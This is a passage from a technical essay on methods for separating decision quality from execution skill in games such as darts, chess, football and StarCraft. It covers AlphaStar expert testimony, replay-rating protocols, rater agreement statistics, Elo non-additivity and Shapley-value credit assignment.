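The decision scores are harder to believe. Six of the ten highest belonged to pitchers from the second group, and the least precise pitcher, Tanner Scott, came third. These pitchers may choose their targets well, but the simulations had shown that imprecision makes decision scores unreliable, and there was no independent measure of a pitcher's decisions to check them against. The differences were also small, with all 20 pitchers scoring between 86 and 98.5 per cent.

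The method also assumes that errors have the same spread for every target, that players know their own precision, and that skill stays constant. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (2023) relaxes the first assumption by fitting a separate error model to each part of the board, and *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) relaxes the last by estimating skill that changes over time.

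### Chess, where execution hardly matters

In chess, players can make their chosen move almost without error, and the record shows exactly what they chose. This leaves only the decision loss, which chess engines are strong enough to estimate.

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position. An earlier study had compared the move played only with the engine's top-ranked move. The other moves matter because the best move is harder to find when several others look almost as good. A player who steers the game into difficult positions may have a high average loss in evaluation without being a poor decision-maker.

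Regan and Haworth described each level of player with two numbers. Sensitivity, s, reflects how small a difference between moves the player can detect, with lower values meaning finer discrimination. Consistency, c, reflects how reliably the player avoids the worse moves. If move i is worse than the best by δᵢ, measured in pawns and adjusted as described below, the model gives it a weight

yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

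and a probability pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where p₀ is the probability of the best move and all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two moves, half a pawn apart, and c is 0.5. A player with s = 0.10 would choose the worse move about 17 per cent of the time, and one with s = 0.16 about 22 per cent. Both values of s lie within the range that Regan and Haworth found for real players.

They fitted the model to over 6,000 games between players of nearly equal rating, from 1600 to 2700 Elo. The fitted values changed smoothly with rating, so move quality alone is a good indicator of a player's strength. They also found little or no sign that ratings had inflated since the 1970s.

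Scoring moves also makes better use of limited data. A professional may consider 50 games a year a lot (Regan 2012, *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*). Fifty results are a small sample, but at 30 scored moves a game, those games contain 1,500 decisions. The model treats each move as independent, but one plan can govern several moves, so these decisions provide less evidence than 1,500 independent ones would.

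Raw losses can mislead even in chess. Players made larger errors, as measured by the engine, when one side was well ahead, so Regan and Haworth scaled down differences between moves in lopsided positions. Scores for a game agent that often takes an early lead might need a similar correction, since its later mistakes may not reduce its chance of winning.

### Choosing a pass and completing it

Football lies between darts and chess. The intended receiver of a pass is often fairly clear, but the pass can still go wrong. Analysts therefore use one model for the chance of completing a pass and another for what it is worth. If p is the chance of completion, v₁ the value of a completed pass and v₀ the value of a failed one, the expected value of the attempt is

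Q = p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀

In an invented example, a player chooses between two passes, with values in expected goals. The safe pass succeeds 80 per cent of the time and is worth 0.05 if completed and −0.01 if not, so Q = 0.038. The risky pass succeeds 40 per cent of the time and is worth 0.12 if completed and −0.02 if not, so Q = 0.036. A player who tries the risky pass has a decision loss of 0.038 − 0.036 = 0.002, whether or not the pass arrives. If it does arrive, the execution loss is 0.036 − 0.12 = −0.084, which is a gain.

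*Choke or Shine?* (Bransen, Robberechts and colleagues, 2019) uses separate models for a player's choice of action, its execution and its expected contribution to the score, and compares each under high and low mental pressure. *un xPass Measuring Soccer Players Creativity* (Robberechts et al.) scores the choice by taking the expected value of the chosen pass and subtracting that of the pass most players would have made. A pass can therefore score well without being the best one available.

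Some measures combine decision and execution in one score. *Pass Evaluation in Women's Olympic Hockey* (2022) compares the value of the best available pass with the value of the pass as the player hit it. A player who picks the right team-mate but sends the puck a few degrees wide can get the same poor score as one who picks the wrong team-mate and passes perfectly. The measure is useful for judging the whole play, but it can't show whether the player should practise passing accurately or choosing whom to pass to.

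### When the evaluator is wrong

Every decision loss depends on the evaluator, and even a chess engine can be wrong. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka, at the search depth they used, played at about 2650 to 2700 Elo, no higher than the best players in their data. So when one of those players rejected the engine's top-ranked move, the player may have been right.

Random errors in the evaluator make a player's decisions look worse, on average, than they are. Suppose a player has ten options, all truly worth 0.50, and the evaluator's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.58, so the player appears to lose about 0.08 per decision even though all the options are equally good. This apparent loss grows with the evaluator's noise and the number of options. One check is to pick the best option with one evaluator and measure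 the loss with a second whose errors are independent of the first's.

An evaluator can also have too little or too much information. *Reinforcement Learning For Football Player Decision Making Analysis* (Pulis and Bajada, 2022) criticises common football models for ignoring where team-mates and opponents are standing. Such a model may recommend a pass through a defender. In StarCraft, an evaluator with access to the whole map in a replay would penalise a player for walking into an ambush hidden by the fog of war. Decision quality depends on what the player knew, so the evaluator should have only that information.

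The evaluator's assumption about execution may matter most when a program plays a human. In the football example, the risky pass was slightly worse for a player who completes it 40 per cent of the time. A better passer might complete it 55 per cent of the time and the safe pass 90 per cent. The risky pass is then worth 0.057 and the safe one 0.044, so the player should choose the risky one. A model built on average players would wrongly record a decision loss for this player and attribute the extra completions to execution.

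Evidence from real games supports this. *Leaving Goals on the Pitch* (2021) finds that football teams differ in where they should shoot immediately rather than move the ball first. In the baseball study, the best aiming point for one sample pitch shifted as the assumed error grew, and it was generally near the middle of the target area for errors above a foot.

The decision loss should therefore come from an evaluator set to the player's own precision. The researcher can first estimate σ and then recalculate the value of every option for that σ. Any error in σ will carry over into the decision loss, so the calculation is worth repeating with the highest and lowest plausible values of σ.

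### Applying the scores to game agents

In Capture the Flag, the agents may have been more accurate than the humans partly because they took fewer long shots. With enough logged shots, a researcher could estimate how often an average human hits at each distance. Comparing the agents' shots with the human hit rate at the same distances would show how much of their accuracy advantage came from better aim and how much from easier shots.

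Larger decisions, such as when to attack in StarCraft, are harder to score because no evaluator for them is as reliable as a chess engine. Many learned agents estimate their own chance of winning, but using that estimate to judge the same agent would be circular, because an agent that relies on a mistaken estimate will seem to have chosen well. Counting how often a player's choices differ from a teacher's is easier, but it treats harmless and disastrous differences alike.

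Recent work also uses language models as evaluators. *GameDirector* (2026) describes a system that generates video of fights against a "boss", a powerful computer-controlled enemy. The paper scores the boss's decisions over 60 seconds by dividing the fight into twelve steps and giving a language model a text log of the distance, the direction and the boss's action at each step, along with descriptions of the boss's skills. A program first has to recognise the boss's actions from the video, but the language model never sees the video, so smooth or clumsy animation can't directly influence the score.

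This separates the choice of an attack from its appearance, but the score does not measure decision loss, because the judge does not estimate how much each option would have changed the chance of winning. Its verdict is therefore closer to a human commentator's opinion than to a chess engine's evaluation. The judge also looks for variety and marks down excessive repetition, so a boss that won by repeating its strongest attack could score badly.

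## Having experts read the replays

An ablation can show that an agent wins fewer games when it is slowed down, but not how speed won any particular game. A strong player who watches the replay can point to a specific cause, such as the agent pulling each damaged unit out of a fight just in time, or having a larger army because it took an extra base five minutes earlier. An expert can also judge big decisions that are hard to score automatically. The method's weakness is that it relies on the expert's opinion of what would otherwise have happened.

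### What experts said about AlphaStar

The most discussed game of December 2018 was the fourth of MaNa's five losses. His army included Immortals, heavy walkers that normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into groups, attacked from several sides at once and won. According to one viewer, the players and presenters at the announcement all thought that no human could have controlled the groups so well. Another participant in the online debate said that critics kept returning to this one game, and that he had not seen anyone claim that the same kind of control explained all of AlphaStar's wins. The players faced a different agent in every game, so what decided the fourth game may not have decided the others.

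In an online question session after the announcement, MaNa said there had been few crucial decisions, "so I would say its mechanics were the reason for victory." Whenever the two armies were about the same size, AlphaStar won the fight. He thought its worst habit was being slow to move from basic units to more advanced ones.

In the same session, however, he also described his own mistakes. When he saw AlphaStar put up many military buildings early, he expected an all-out attack, as he would from a human, so he defended too heavily and neglected his economy. AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept enough of an economy to keep playing, but he did not realise this during the five games. His testimony therefore supports two explanations, AlphaStar's control of its units and his own lack of information about how it played, but he did not say how much each contributed.

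TLO, who had lost the other five games, noticed instead that the agents handled narrow passages and ramps badly and often pulled back a large force to deal with a small raid. He also found them worse at multitasking than he had expected. MaNa played later, stronger agents, which explains why their multitasking looked better in the Stalker game. TLO thought AlphaStar's bursts of speed might be a problem but that it was too early to tell. He blamed his losses partly on his inexperience with Protoss against Protoss.

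TLO's best-known judgement concerns the later version, with the camera and the tighter action cap. In a statement that Vinyals and colleagues published with their results, he called its control "excellent and precise" but said that it "doesn't feel superhuman". He added that the agent did not always notice everything when he attacked in several places, which made it seem more human. TLO was not a neutral judge, since he was a co-author who had advised on the limits, and he knew what he was playing against. He also claimed only that a human could "theoretically achieve" such control, so it could still be better than any human achieves in practice. Liu's count of effective actions, which favoured AlphaStar, is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

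David Silver of DeepMind was more guarded than either player. He said in the question session that it was hard to tell why AlphaStar won or lost any individual game.

### What people notice in a replay

Studies at Oregon State University of how people assess StarCraft players suggest caution about unaided opinions. For *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues recruited 20 students who had played StarCraft but did not study computer science. The students worked in pairs on a 16-minute replay, which they could pause, rewind and slow down. The researchers told them that one player was an unfinished AI with some flaws, although both were human professionals. Each pair wrote down every "key decision point", an event critically important to the outcome.

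The pairs recorded 228 such points, but in the same game one pair found 11 and another found 65. Half concerned building, and 98 concerned fighting. Only 23 concerned scouting, the search for information about the opponent.

Eight of the ten pairs listed new bases among the decisive events, because a larger economy supports a larger army. The players had founded eight bases, but only one pair recorded all of them. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the omissions to distractions, eight of which were fights or units that seemed about to fight. Once the fighting began, the pairs wrote almost nothing about scouting, although the players kept doing it.

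Taking more time may help students find all the bases, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The pair that found all eight spent 55 minutes on the replay and rewound it 12 times. The pair that took longest, 61 minutes, recorded 28 points about fighting and missed some bases. These students were also far from expert, averaging 140 hours of StarCraft II experience.

Professional commentators know the game much better but have to talk while it is running. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) analysed 16 of them, working in pairs, in ten tournament games. Of their 1,024 explanations, 595 included what was happening and 376 what might happen next. Only 27 explained why a player had done something, and 6 explained why a player had not. The researchers suggest that explaining why takes longer because it connects two moments in the game, and the next event usually interrupts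 the explanation. One pair was watching a fight at one player's base while the other player lost a base elsewhere, and had to work out afterwards what had happened. The commentators looked up statistics about earlier play 13 times, 10 of them just after a fight.

Live commentary is therefore a poor record of causes, even when the commentators are excellent. However, they switched 36 times to a view that showed only what one player could see, usually to judge how much that player had learned by scouting. Anyone assessing a decision from a replay needs the same view.

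Experts' ratings can also differ from win rates. Dodge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 20 experienced players rated StarCraft programs after playing against them. The players' ranking differed from the one based on win rates in competitions between programs. The players may still have been right, since a program that beats other programs may do badly against people.

A newer assessment, in *AVA* (2025), compared a StarCraft II agent built on a vision-language model with agents trained by reinforcement learning, without telling raters which type they were watching. Each rater watched ten replays in random order, five of each type, and gave scores from 1 to 5 for coherent reasoning, similarity to human play and not exploiting bugs in the game's own AI. The last score matters because that AI heads only for its enemy's starting point and stops if the enemy moves out of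 range, so an agent can win by exploiting this behavior.

The random order and the hidden labels are sound. The score for coherent reasoning is less useful here, because it covers both knowledge of which units beat which and "operational skills" such as positioning and targeting. An agent with clumsy plans and excellent targeting could get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. To distinguish decisions from execution, the raters would have to score them separately.

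### Four ways to misread a game

Raters who know the result of an attack will find reasons for it in hindsight. The attack looks bold to them if it succeeded and reckless if it failed, even if the player had the same information and the same chances in both cases. The simplest remedy is to stop the replay before the outcome is visible and ask raters what the player should do next.

Raters can mistake an agent's habits for deliberate strategy. In its fifth win against MaNa, AlphaStar put up a building inside his base. One viewer thought this was a deliberate distraction and that AlphaStar's placement of buildings at home was a feint, though he conceded that it might all be random noise. Oriol Vinyals said that agents sometimes cancelled a building after the opponent had seen it, which looks like deception, but that it was hard to know why. Some of AlphaStar's habits had no purpose in the game.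 For example, it repeated move commands, probably because it had learned from people who do so. A rater can test a supposed trick by checking other games. If the agent cancels buildings just as often when the opponent hasn't seen them, it is probably not trying to deceive anyone.

People make the opposite mistake when they believe a human is a machine. A student in Penney and colleagues' study, told that a professional player was an AI, watched the player's rapid clicking and concluded that "he must have been programmed to spam". No group saw the same replay with correct labels, so the study can't show how much the false label changed people's judgements overall.

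Experts can mistake unfamiliar play for error. They could easily have marked AlphaStar's extra workers as a mistake, but MaNa copied the idea in the live game of January 2019 and won. He said afterwards that it had worked well in that game, but that he could not yet tell whether it was right in general. Raters should be similarly cautious and mark a strange choice as unresolved unless they can say how it hurt the agent's position.

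Experts reading a replay may give the last battle too much credit. Suppose a model estimates the agent's chance of winning throughout a game. The chance is 50 per cent when the agent builds an extra base in the fifth minute, and the added income raises it to 80 per cent by the tenth. In the twelfth minute the agent wins a spectacular battle, and its chance rises to 98 per cent. The battle added 18 percentage points and the extra income added 30, but most viewers would remember the battle. Korzekwa thinks a late battle probably won AlphaStar its second game against MaNa, and may be giving that battle too much credit in the same way.

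### A protocol for reading replays

The organiser should choose which moments the experts will rate before any of them sees the games, since experts who choose for themselves pick very different ones. A reasonable rule is to include every 30-second period in which the estimated chance of winning changes by at least 15 percentage points. The estimate should come from a model other than the agent under study. Because a new base improves the chance of winning slowly and may never cause such a jump, the rule should also include every new base and every change of army type. Adding a few randomly chosen quiet periods will keep the experts from assuming that something decisive happened in every period.

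The organiser then removes the names, the counters that display action rates and the end of the game. Speed is harder to hide, because it is part of what the raters must judge. Splitting the rating into two rounds solves most of this problem. In the first round, the raters see still images taken every few seconds from one player's point of view, and write down what they would do. In the second, they see the same period in motion and judge how well the player carried out the plan. Some agents will still be recognisable, as AlphaStar was online because it never used control groups. The raters should therefore guess at the end which player was the program. If they are right much more than half the time, they were not really judging blind.

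At least two experts with no connection to the agent's developers then label each moment independently. They ask what a strong human could have done from the same position.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Plan | A strong human with the same knowledge would have chosen differently, and the choice made the difference |
| Execution | A strong human would have made the same choice but could not have carried it out as well |
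| Information | The player could see something that a human in the same position could not, or the opponent lacked knowledge that would have changed the result |
| Luck | The result turned on something neither player could have known or controlled, such as two armies passing just out of sight of each other |

If a strong human would have done the same thing equally well, the opponent's play is probably the explanation, and the raters should apply the test to the opponent. Sometimes a human would have chosen differently only because no human could carry out the agent's plan, which may be true of splitting the Stalkers against MaNa's Immortals. Neither "plan" nor "execution" properly describes such a moment, so the raters should leave it unresolved and say why.

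Experts can still only guess whether a strong human could have done what the agent did. For the few moments that matter most, the organiser can ask strong players to take over from the recorded position. If several of them win the same fight against a comparable opponent, the agent did not need superhuman control to win it.

### How far the raters agree

In an invented study, two experts examine 60 moments. Both experts label 50 of them, and at least one expert leaves each of the other 10 unresolved. The table shows the labels for the 50, with the first expert's in the rows and the second's in the columns.

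| | Plan | Execution | Information | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Execution | 3 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Information | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Luck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 50 |

The raters agree on the diagonal, in 12 + 14 + 4 + 3 = 33 cases, so their raw agreement is 33/50, or 66 per cent. Some of that would happen by chance. The first rater says "plan" 20 times in 50 and the second 18 times in 50, so if they labelled at random in these proportions, both would say "plan" in 20/50 × 18/50 = 14.4 per cent of cases. Doing the same for the other labels and adding the results gives

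pₑ = (20×18 + 18×20 + 7×8 + 5×4) / 50² = 0.318

Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters exceed this chance level, as a share of the most they could exceed it by. With pₒ as the raw agreement,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.66 − 0.318) / (1 − 0.318) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. Two raters who each chose "execution" at random 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of the moments, but their expected kappa would be zero.

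With only 50 moments, the 95 per cent interval for this kappa runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. The true uncertainty is larger if many of the moments come from the same few games. Other measures of agreement give different values for the same labels. Dodge and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two raters share by the number of distinct labels they applied between them. They reported an index of 80 per cent for two researchers who sorted the commentators' explanations. For the invented table, the index is 33/67, or 49 per cent. Neither the Jaccard index nor raw agreement corrects for agreement by chance.

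The 17 disagreements are worth reading one by one. Eight are between plan and execution, the distinction the study is meant to draw. The raters can discuss the disagreements after they finish rating, but the report should give the agreement from before the discussion, when neither could influence the other. High agreement would not prove the raters right, since two experts trained in the same style of play may misjudge an unfamiliar strategy in the same way.

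Both raters chose "execution" for 14 of the 60 moments. At least one chose it for 24 of the 50 that both labelled, and counting the 10 unresolved moments as execution would raise the total to 34. Execution therefore decided between 23 and 57 per cent of the moments, and by the same reasoning plans decided between 20 and 60 per cent. These two experts could explain many individual fights, but their labels do not show whether the agent's plans or its execution decided more of them.

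## Why the contributions do not add up

Even exact measurements of an agent's execution and decisions would usually not add up to its win rate. This non-additivity appears even when the two abilities have no effect on each other, because the curve that turns skill into win probability is S-shaped. On the standard Elo scale,

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the agent's rating lead over its opponents. In an invented example, an agent starts level with its opponents. Better decisions would add 200 points to its rating and better execution 400, whether or not it already has the other advantage.

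| Advantages | D | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50.0% |
| Decisions only | 200 | 76.0% |
| Execution only | 400 | 90.9% |
| Both | 600 | 96.9% |

Adding only the decision advantage to the starting agent raises its win rate by 26.0 percentage points, and adding only the execution advantage raises it by 40.9, for a total of 66.9. Removing only the decision advantage from the finished agent lowers its win rate by 6.0 points, and removing only the execution advantage lowers it by 21.0, for a total of 27.0. Adding both advantages to the starting agent raises its win rate by 46.9 points.

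The totals differ because the curve flattens near the top. An agent that already wins 90.9 per cent of its games can gain at most 9.1 points, however good its decisions become. A test-time ablation always removes an advantage from a finished agent, so two separate ablations of a strong agent can make both of its advantages look small. In this example, the two ablations would leave about 20 of the 46.9 points unexplained.

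Two people could use the same four win rates to support opposite conclusions. A critic who adds execution first credits execution with 40.9 of the 46.9 points (87 per cent), while a defender who adds decisions first credits decisions with 26.0 points (55 per cent).

Against much stronger opponents, the error is in the opposite direction. If the opponents were 600 rating points better, the four win rates would be 3.1, 9.1, 24.0 and 50.0 per cent. The gains from adding each advantage singly would then sum to 27.0 percentage points, and the losses from removing each singly would sum to 66.9.

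### Counting in odds instead of percentages

A win rate of 76.0 per cent means odds of 3.16 to 1, and 90.9 per cent means odds of 10 to 1. With both advantages the odds are 31.6 to 1, which is 3.16 × 10. Since the odds multiply, their logarithms add. A researcher can convert each win rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), or to Elo points, 400 log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), and report differences on that scale. Decisions are then worth 200 Elo points and execution 400, whichever is added first.

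Elo differences still depend on the opponents. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish. Giving the old version eight times as much computation, roughly the improvement in desktop computers over those years, raised its rating by 189 Elo. The new version leads the old one by 379 Elo on a rating list based on games among many engines, but by 631 in tests between Stockfish versions. Faster computers therefore account for 50 or 30 per cent of the gap, depending on which measurement is used.

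The post credits better software with the rest of the gain, which is correct only if the effects of speed and software add up on the Elo scale. To check this, someone would also have to slow the new version by a factor of eight and see whether it lost 189 points.

### Averaging over both orders

One way to divide the gain in win rate between execution and decisions is to average each one's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. Execution adds 40.9 percentage points if it comes first and 21.0 if it comes second, an average of 30.9. Decisions add 26.0 points if they come first and 6.0 if they come second, an average of 16.0. These averages are called Shapley values, and they always sum to the total gain, here 46.9 points.

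With more than two contributions, the average covers every possible order. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) computed this average for language models that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. They divided the work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and giving the final answer. They filled each role with the model from either before or after reinforcement learning, and ran all 2⁴ = 16 combinations on the same 1,000 questions. A role's Shapley value is the accuracy gained by switching it to the trained model, averaged over all 24 orders in which the roles can be switched.

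The shares can vary widely between trained agents. Two agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B with different algorithms gained 22.7 and 20.8 points on the same set of questions. The decision to search or answer received 9 per cent of the credit in one agent and 77 per cent in the other, which nearly always used all four of its allowed searches. Reasoning received 40 per cent in one and −27 per cent in the other. A negative share means that switching to the trained model's reasoning lowered accuracy on average. Chandradevan and colleagues do not report shares when the total gain is below four points, because dividing by a small total makes the percentages unstable.

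#### Why the split is a convention

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defends Shapley values on the usual grounds that only they satisfy certain axioms. The shares must sum to the total. Contributors that always add the same amount must get equal shares, and one that never adds anything must get nothing. If two sets of results are added together, each contributor's shares must add too.

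These rules for dividing credit are reasonable, but they are conventions, so no experiment could show that execution really contributed 30.9 points rather than 40.9 or 21.0. Each figure is a correct answer to a different question, and 30.9 is a compromise between the other two.

The split also depends on how the researcher lists the contributions. Suppose an agent wins only when it has both good decisions and good execution, so each gets half the credit. If the researcher splits execution into speed and precision, and the agent needs all three to win, each gets a third, and the share for decisions falls even though the agent has not changed.

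The choice of opponents also affects the split. In the 200/400 example, decisions are credited with 34 per cent of the gain in win rate, but this would fall to 30 per cent against opponents 300 points stronger.

The four win rates themselves, with the number of games behind each, are the most useful results to publish. Readers can use them to calculate the gains in either order, the Elo differences and the Shapley values, but they can't recover the four win rates from the Shapley values alone. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so studying decisions and all five mechanical channels would take 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or 12,800 games at 200 games each.

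### Scale or real interaction?

In the 200/400 example, the percentages fail to add up only because of the scale. In a real interaction, the value of execution depends on the decisions it carries out, or the value of the decisions depends on how well they are executed, and converting to log-odds does not remove the mismatch.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, define interaction as separate effects failing to add, so whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the effects. In one of their medical examples, smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos exposure by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. If the two effects multiplied, the combined figure would be about 221. If the extra risks added, it would be 30.9, and the difference between 30.9 and 43.1 could be due to chance. The data therefore show a strong interaction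 on the multiplicative scale but no clear interaction on the additive scale.

One recommendation is to use a scale that people can interpret, even if the effects add up more neatly on another. For game agents, percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many more games an advantage wins against a particular pool of opponents. Log-odds are better for predicting how much the same advantage would help against weaker or stronger opponents.

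#### The four-cell test

A crossed experiment supplies the four win rates. The researcher converts each one to Elo points and calculates

I = D(both) − D(decisions only) − D(execution only) + D(neither)

In the example this is 600 − 200 − 400 + 0 = 0, so there is no interaction. The same sum in percentage points is about −20, which a reader could mistake for evidence that execution and decisions interfere with each other.

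If the agent with both advantages won only 94.0 per cent of its games, D(both) would be 478 and I would be −122. The two advantages would partly replace each other. A positive I would mean that together they contributed more than the sum of their separate contributions.

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects add. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows this with simulated data in which taking the logarithm of the outcome removes the interaction. But if a plan raises a fast agent's win rate and lowers a slow one's, the interaction remains on every scale, because changing the scale cannot turn a loss into a gain.

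#### Two language models

The search agents provide real examples of both kinds of interaction. Chandradevan and colleagues report enough detail to calculate the effect of adding each trained role to the original model and of removing each from the trained model. The table covers one set of questions and uses accuracy instead of win rate.

| | Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B base |
|---|---|---|
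| Accuracy before training | 21.8% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy after training | 41.3% | 44.2% |
| Real gain, in points | 19.5 | 31.6 |
| Sum of the four gains, added singly | 34.6 | 7.0 |
| Sum of the four losses, removed singly | 14.1 | 74.3 |
| Final accuracy predicted by adding the four gains in log-odds | 62% | 19% |

The roles' contributions still don't add up in log-odds for either model, as the last row shows. With 1,000 questions per combination, chance can't explain differences of more than 20 points. In the Qwen model, the trained roles overlap, and improving one leaves less for the others to improve. In the Llama model, the trained roles depend on one another.

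Llama's reasoning and its decisions about searching are the clearest example of contributions that do not add up. Trained reasoning alone raised accuracy by 0.1 points, and trained decisions alone lowered it by 2.5 points, but together they raised it by 6.4 points. The interaction is equivalent to about 126 Elo, nearly four times its standard error. Changing the scale may not be able to remove the interaction, because trained decisions lowered accuracy with the old reasoning and raised it with the new. But the 2.5-point loss is small enough to be chance.

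Shapley values do not show how much one component depends on the others. They give Llama's reasoning 10.3 points, the second-largest share, although trained reasoning achieves almost nothing by itself. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore advise reading the shares together with the interaction terms.

In chess, speed and software interact. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a modern program's lead over older ones shrinks on very slow computers, because no algorithm can do much with so little computation. The leads are measured in Elo, so the flattening of the win-rate curve doesn't explain why they shrink. In agents that learn, an interaction can also arise during training.

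### The test depends on the curve

Converting win rates to Elo points is valid only if results follow the Elo curve, and chess results did not follow it exactly. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the international chess federation found that results did not match the probabilities in its handbook, and it adjusted its rating system in March 2024 to make them match.

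StarCraft II's Battle.net ratings use the normal curve Φ(D/568) instead of the Elo curve. The divisor is 568 when both ratings are as certain as the system allows. It rises to 800, which flattens the curve, when both are as uncertain as the system allows. Vinyals and colleagues found that this model closely matched the results of both AlphaStar and strong human players.

On the normal curve, the win rates of 76.0, 90.9 and 96.9 per cent correspond to leads of 401, 758 and 1,063 points. The two separate advantages sum to 1,159, so the interaction is −96 points, compared with zero on the Elo curve. If the effects added on the normal curve, the agent with both advantages would win 97.9 per cent of its games instead of 96.9. With 200 games, the 96.9 per cent win rate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so the data could not show which curve was right.

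Choosing stronger opponents largely avoids the problem. Against opponents 300 Elo better, the four agents would win 15.1, 36.0, 64.0 and 84.9 per cent of their games. Both curves then give an interaction of exactly zero, because the curves and the win rates are all symmetrical about 50 per cent. An experimenter who can't justify a particular curve should look for opponents against whom the four win rates fall evenly on either side of 50 per cent. If the two curves still give different results, the report should give both results.

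### Mixed opponent pools

Log-odds can be misleading even when the Elo curve is exactly right for every opponent. Suppose half the pool is 400 points weaker than the starting agent and half is 400 points stronger. Decisions still contribute 200 Elo and execution 400 against every opponent.

| Advantages | Win rate, weaker half | Win rate, stronger half | Average | Elo calculated from the average |
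|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Decisions only | 96.9% | 24.0% | 60.5% | 74 |
| Execution only | 99.0% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 186 |
| Both | 99.7% | 76.0% | 87.8% | 343 |

The averages make decisions look worth 74 Elo instead of 200, and execution 186 instead of 400. They also produce an interaction of 343 − 74 − 186 = +83, although there is no interaction against any single opponent. The average of two S-shaped curves with different centres is a flatter curve with a different shape, so the Elo formula does not fit it.

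The researcher can fix this by calculating the Elo differences separately for each opponent and then averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A logistic regression, which fits log-odds directly, does the same in one step if it includes a separate term for each opponent.

Matchmaking adds another difficulty because services such as Battle.net choose opponents by rating, so an agent weakened by a handicap soon meets weaker players. Its win rate may then return to about 50 per cent even if the handicap was severe, and only its rating will show the loss.

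### When one rating is not enough

Elo ratings also require the players' leads to add up. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A must lead C by 200. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that the ratings can fail when leads do not add up this way, even if the players have a clear order of strength.

In one of their examples, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, while player 2 easily beats player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 55 per cent of games against each opponent, and player 2 wins 95 per cent against player 3. Player 2 then has the best total score and gets the highest Elo rating. Elo predicts that player 2 will beat player 1 in 61 per cent of games, although player 1 wins 55 per cent. Similarly, a handicapped agent in an ablation could get a higher rating than the original because it beats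 weak opponents more heavily, even if it loses to the original.

Adding near-copies of an opponent to the pool can make Elo ratings less accurate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent and A beats C 90 per cent. Elo ratings fitted to these results predict that A will beat B 67 per cent of the time. Adding one exact copy of C to the pool raises the prediction to 73 per cent, and adding a very large number of copies brings it close to 89 per cent, although A still beats B only 55 per cent of the time. Saved versions of one training run are often near-copies, so a pool made up of them risks the same distortion.

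A single rating cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If each of three agents wins 70 per cent of its games against the next in the cycle, all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every matchup.

Cycles can reverse the result of an ablation when the mix of opponents changes. In a hypothetical case, a fast agent wins 70 per cent of its games against opponent B and 30 per cent against opponent C, while its slowed version wins 30 per cent against B and 70 per cent against C. If nine tenths of the games are against B, the fast agent wins 66 per cent overall and the slow one 34 per cent, so speed seems to help. If nine tenths are against C, speed seems to hurt by the same amount.

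AlphaStar's training league held almost 900 players, or about 120 million possible groups of three. Roughly one in forty of these groups, about 3 million, formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, if the researchers counted each group once. Only about 200 cycles involved main agents alone, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so a pool of main agents is better suited to a single rating. But human opponents may also look for weaknesses, as exploiters do, so results against exploiters are worth reporting separately.

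Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, u and v, instead of one. The log-odds that player i beats player j are uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. If every v is 1, this reduces to uᵢ − uⱼ, as in Elo, but other values can represent cycles. In their tests on results from real games, the method predicted match-ups better than Elo. However, it would not give one figure for the value of execution, because an advantage in execution could change both numbers.

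### How many games it takes

The standard error of an Elo lead calculated from n games without draws is approximately

174 / √(n·p·(1 − p))

where p is the win rate. It grows quickly as p approaches 100 per cent, because the estimate then depends on a handful of losses.

| Win rate | Standard error with 200 games | Games needed for a standard error of 25 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 25 Elo | about 190 |
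| 76.0% | 29 Elo | about 260 |
| 90.9% | 43 Elo | about 580 |
| 96.9% | 71 Elo | about 1,630 |

The value of decisions is 200 Elo whether the researcher adds them to the starting agent or removes them from the finished one, but with 200 games per cell the standard error is 38 Elo in the first case and 83 in the second. An agent that wins 96.9 per cent of its 200 games loses only about six, so two more or fewer losses would change the estimate considerably.

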